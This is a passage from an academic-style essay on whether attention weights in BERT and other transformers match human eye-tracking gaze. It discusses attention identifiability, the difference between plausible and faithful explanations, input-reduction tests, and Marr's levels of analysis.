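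The mixing of tokens across layers adds to the problem. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each vector in BERT. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector at its position after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the token's own input in 30% of cases. The vectors still keep a trace of their original tokens, since a linear calculation could identify 93% of them from the last layer.

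Brunner and colleagues also proved that for long texts, infinitely many sets of attention weights give the same output. Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. When the values are vectors with *d* entries, such alternatives exist whenever the text has more than *d* + 1 tokens. In BERT base, *d* is 64 for each head. A ZuCo sentence of 20 words is usually short enough for its weights to be unique. With a passage of 300 tokens, there are at least 235 independent ways (300 − 64 − 1) to change the weights without changing the output.

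The objection from Wiegreffe and Pinter applies here too, because BERT computes only one of these sets. But if part of a weight has no effect on the output, a correlation between that part and gaze doesn't show how the network reaches its answer. Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting this part and analysing what remains, which they call effective attention. Effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two diverge as texts get longer.

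### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly treats an attention map as a starting point. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that attention maps alone aren't enough. It describes attention rollout and relevance propagation as standard methods for transformers. Relevance propagation passes the output score back through all parts of the network. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), attention maps can suggest plausible hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the attention heads.

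Dangal and Shakya (2026) ran such a test on small decoders in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. The change had no effect on the performance of GPT-2 or the smallest Llama 3.2. A larger Llama showed early signs of harm, and gains and losses roughly cancelled out in OPT. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter through the information in their vectors rather than through the attention they receive.

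The evidence is limited because the experiments measured performance mostly at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, without a check that attention had increased there, and the Llama tests used only two random seeds. The experiments also changed attention to function words, and the result might differ for words that contain an answer. Chen and colleagues, for example, raised accuracy when they moved an image network's attention to the relevant objects.

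*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports a more favourable result for attention. Its method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each attention head when predicting how a model's output changes if part of its input is removed. Its predictions are about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. Attention weights therefore do contain information about what a model relies on, but extracting it takes training.

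Zou and colleagues fitted 144 coefficients to reading times. The coefficients that best predict reading times may not be the ones that best predict the effect of removing words. A study could fit both sets for the same network and passages and check whether they are largest for the same heads. If they were, the match with gaze would involve heads that the network depends on.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

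An explanation is plausible if it looks right to people, and faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. Comparing attention with gaze can test only plausibility. Suppose a network answers "Michigan" because that is the most common answer in its training data, while its attention falls on the sentence about the positive sample. The attention map is plausible and matches the readers' gaze, but it isn't faithful.

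A faithful explanation can also look odd to people, for example when the network's answer is wrong. As Serrano and Smith point out, such an explanation shows the real reasons for the mistake. A developer trying to fix the network would want to see it.

Researchers can even train a network to have misleading attention. Bastings and Filippova describe work by Danish Pruthi and colleagues, who reduced the attention weights on certain words that the network still relied on. Training attention to resemble gaze carries a similar risk, since the weights may come to look more human while the network continues to use other information.

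Testing faithfulness requires changing something and measuring the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions. The importance scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated margin, and the model's training must have included such changes. Without the second condition, deleting words might disrupt a network's output simply because the resulting text is unfamiliar.

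### Feeding BERT the words people looked at

Brandl and colleagues tested how closely the same word scores resembled gaze and how useful they were to a network. In their input-reduction test, they gradually gave a fine-tuned BERT the words of a sentence, starting with the highest-ranked, and recorded the probability of the correct label. A good ranking makes this probability rise quickly.

Suppose the sentence is "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, shared a Nobel Prize" and the correct label is "award". If a ranking starts with "Nobel" and "Prize", BERT might need only those two words to predict the label. If people looked longest at "Warsaw" and "Curie", BERT would need four words from the gaze ranking.

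In the real data, the best rankings came from applying relevance propagation to two small networks that Brandl and colleagues had trained on the tasks from scratch, a CNN and the attention network. On relation search, human gaze came next, ahead of attention flow from BERT, RoBERTa and T5, so the words people looked at longest were a better guide to which words BERT needed than BERT's own attention flow.

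On relation search, BERT's attention flow had a higher Pearson correlation with gaze than the small attention network did, but the network's ranking of words was far more useful to BERT. Word scores that resemble human gaze more closely can therefore be less faithful.

The small networks have an advantage partly because they concentrate their scores on few words. The small attention network's scores were equivalent to equal weights on about 3.5 words, and the CNN's to equal weights on about 8, both fewer than for human gaze or BERT's flow. Ranking a few decisive words highest, as these networks do, improves results on this test. BERT also had to classify sentence fragments, which it had probably not seen in training, so the results don't satisfy the second condition above.

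Brandl and colleagues infer that human reading is suboptimal for the task and strongly shaped by habits from normal reading. The test doesn't show this, though it may be true. A reader has to look at other words to discover that "Nobel" is the one that matters, whereas a relevance score ranks the words after the network has processed the whole sentence. The time a reader spends finding the answer therefore appears wasted in this test, even if no reader could have avoided it.

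### Possible reasons for a match

Zou and colleagues' hypothesis concerns Marr's computational level, the goal of a process. Marr also described an algorithmic level, the representations and steps a system uses, and an implementation level, the physical parts that carry them out. Two people who add the same numbers, one on paper and the other on an abacus, solve the same problem with different steps.

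A match between human gaze and neural attention could in principle arise because readers and models perform a similar task or follow similar steps, though nobody expects their physical mechanisms to be alike. It could also come from the text itself, without any similarity in the task or the steps.

| Possible reason for the match | Marr's level | What else should then be true |
|---|---|---|
| The task makes the same words useful | Computational | The match depends on the question and improves as the network learns the task |
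| Both respond to the same text statistics, such as word frequency | None in particular | The match appears without a question and shrinks after controls for word properties |
| Both go through similar steps | Algorithmic | The network also predicts the order of fixations, returns to earlier words, and the effect of changing a word |

Most of the evidence from reading is consistent with people and networks responding to the same text statistics, since pretrained networks already match human gaze nearly as well as fine-tuned ones. The best evidence that people and networks solve the task in a similar way is the closer match to gaze after fine-tuning on local exam questions.

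The dispute about attention weights complicates that second interpretation. If a network can answer equally well with very different weights, the task alone doesn't determine where attention should go and can't fully explain why the network's attention resembles gaze. Something else, such as pretraining, must have favoured the human-like pattern. Researchers could examine this by training several networks that answer the exam questions equally well but attend differently, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did for classification. If only the networks with human-like attention generalised to new kinds of passages, that would be good evidence that such attention helps with the task.

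Evidence that people and models process text in similar steps is weakest. A person fixates one place at a time and sees the surrounding words less clearly, while BERT processes every word at once, so Velichkovsky and colleagues warn that a model can predict eye movements well without using the same mechanisms as people. Decoders predict some of the jumps back to earlier words, which comes closer to testing the steps than predicting total looking time does. But researchers fitted those predictions to human data, and a network's weights could contain the information needed to predict the jumps even if the network never does anything similar.

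### What a mismatch can mean

A mismatch has at least as many possible causes as a match. The network may reach the answer using different words than people do, which would be a real difference. Or it may use the same words, but the attention weights don't reflect this because the information has moved to another position or because vector lengths cancel out the weights. Something similar may have happened in Shen's experiment with images, where the model depended on the regions people had sharpened but its raw attention barely matched them.

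A mismatch may also arise because the reader has to spend time on a long, rare name that is irrelevant to the question. A network that gives this name little weight might model reading less well but identify the relevant words better. Velichkovsky and colleagues add that a representation can contain information about meaning even if it doesn't predict gaze.

### Two uses of the comparison

Attention weights are useful for research on reading if they predict something about eye movements that existing theories miss, even if they don't explain the network's answers. Brandl and colleagues argue from the good match between BERT and human gaze that models such as E-Z Reader underestimate how much readers rely on which words tend to occur together. They also note that transformers fail to capture how gaze depends on word length. Comparing the two kinds of model thus suggests what each one lacks,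 and psychologists can test these suggestions with new sentences.

This defence is enough for the claim that attention weights are useful predictors of gaze, but not for the claim that people distribute attention in the best way for a task. If the network's weights have little effect on its answers, they can't show which distribution of attention serves the task. Researchers who make the second claim should therefore also report how much accuracy falls when they fix the weights at equal values.

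The objection to the comparison is stronger for someone who wants to know why a network gave a particular answer. Agreement with gaze shows that people also looked at the highlighted words. A more informative way to find out whether the answer "Michigan" depended on the sentence about the positive sample is to replace "Michigan" in that sentence with another state and see whether the network's answer changes.
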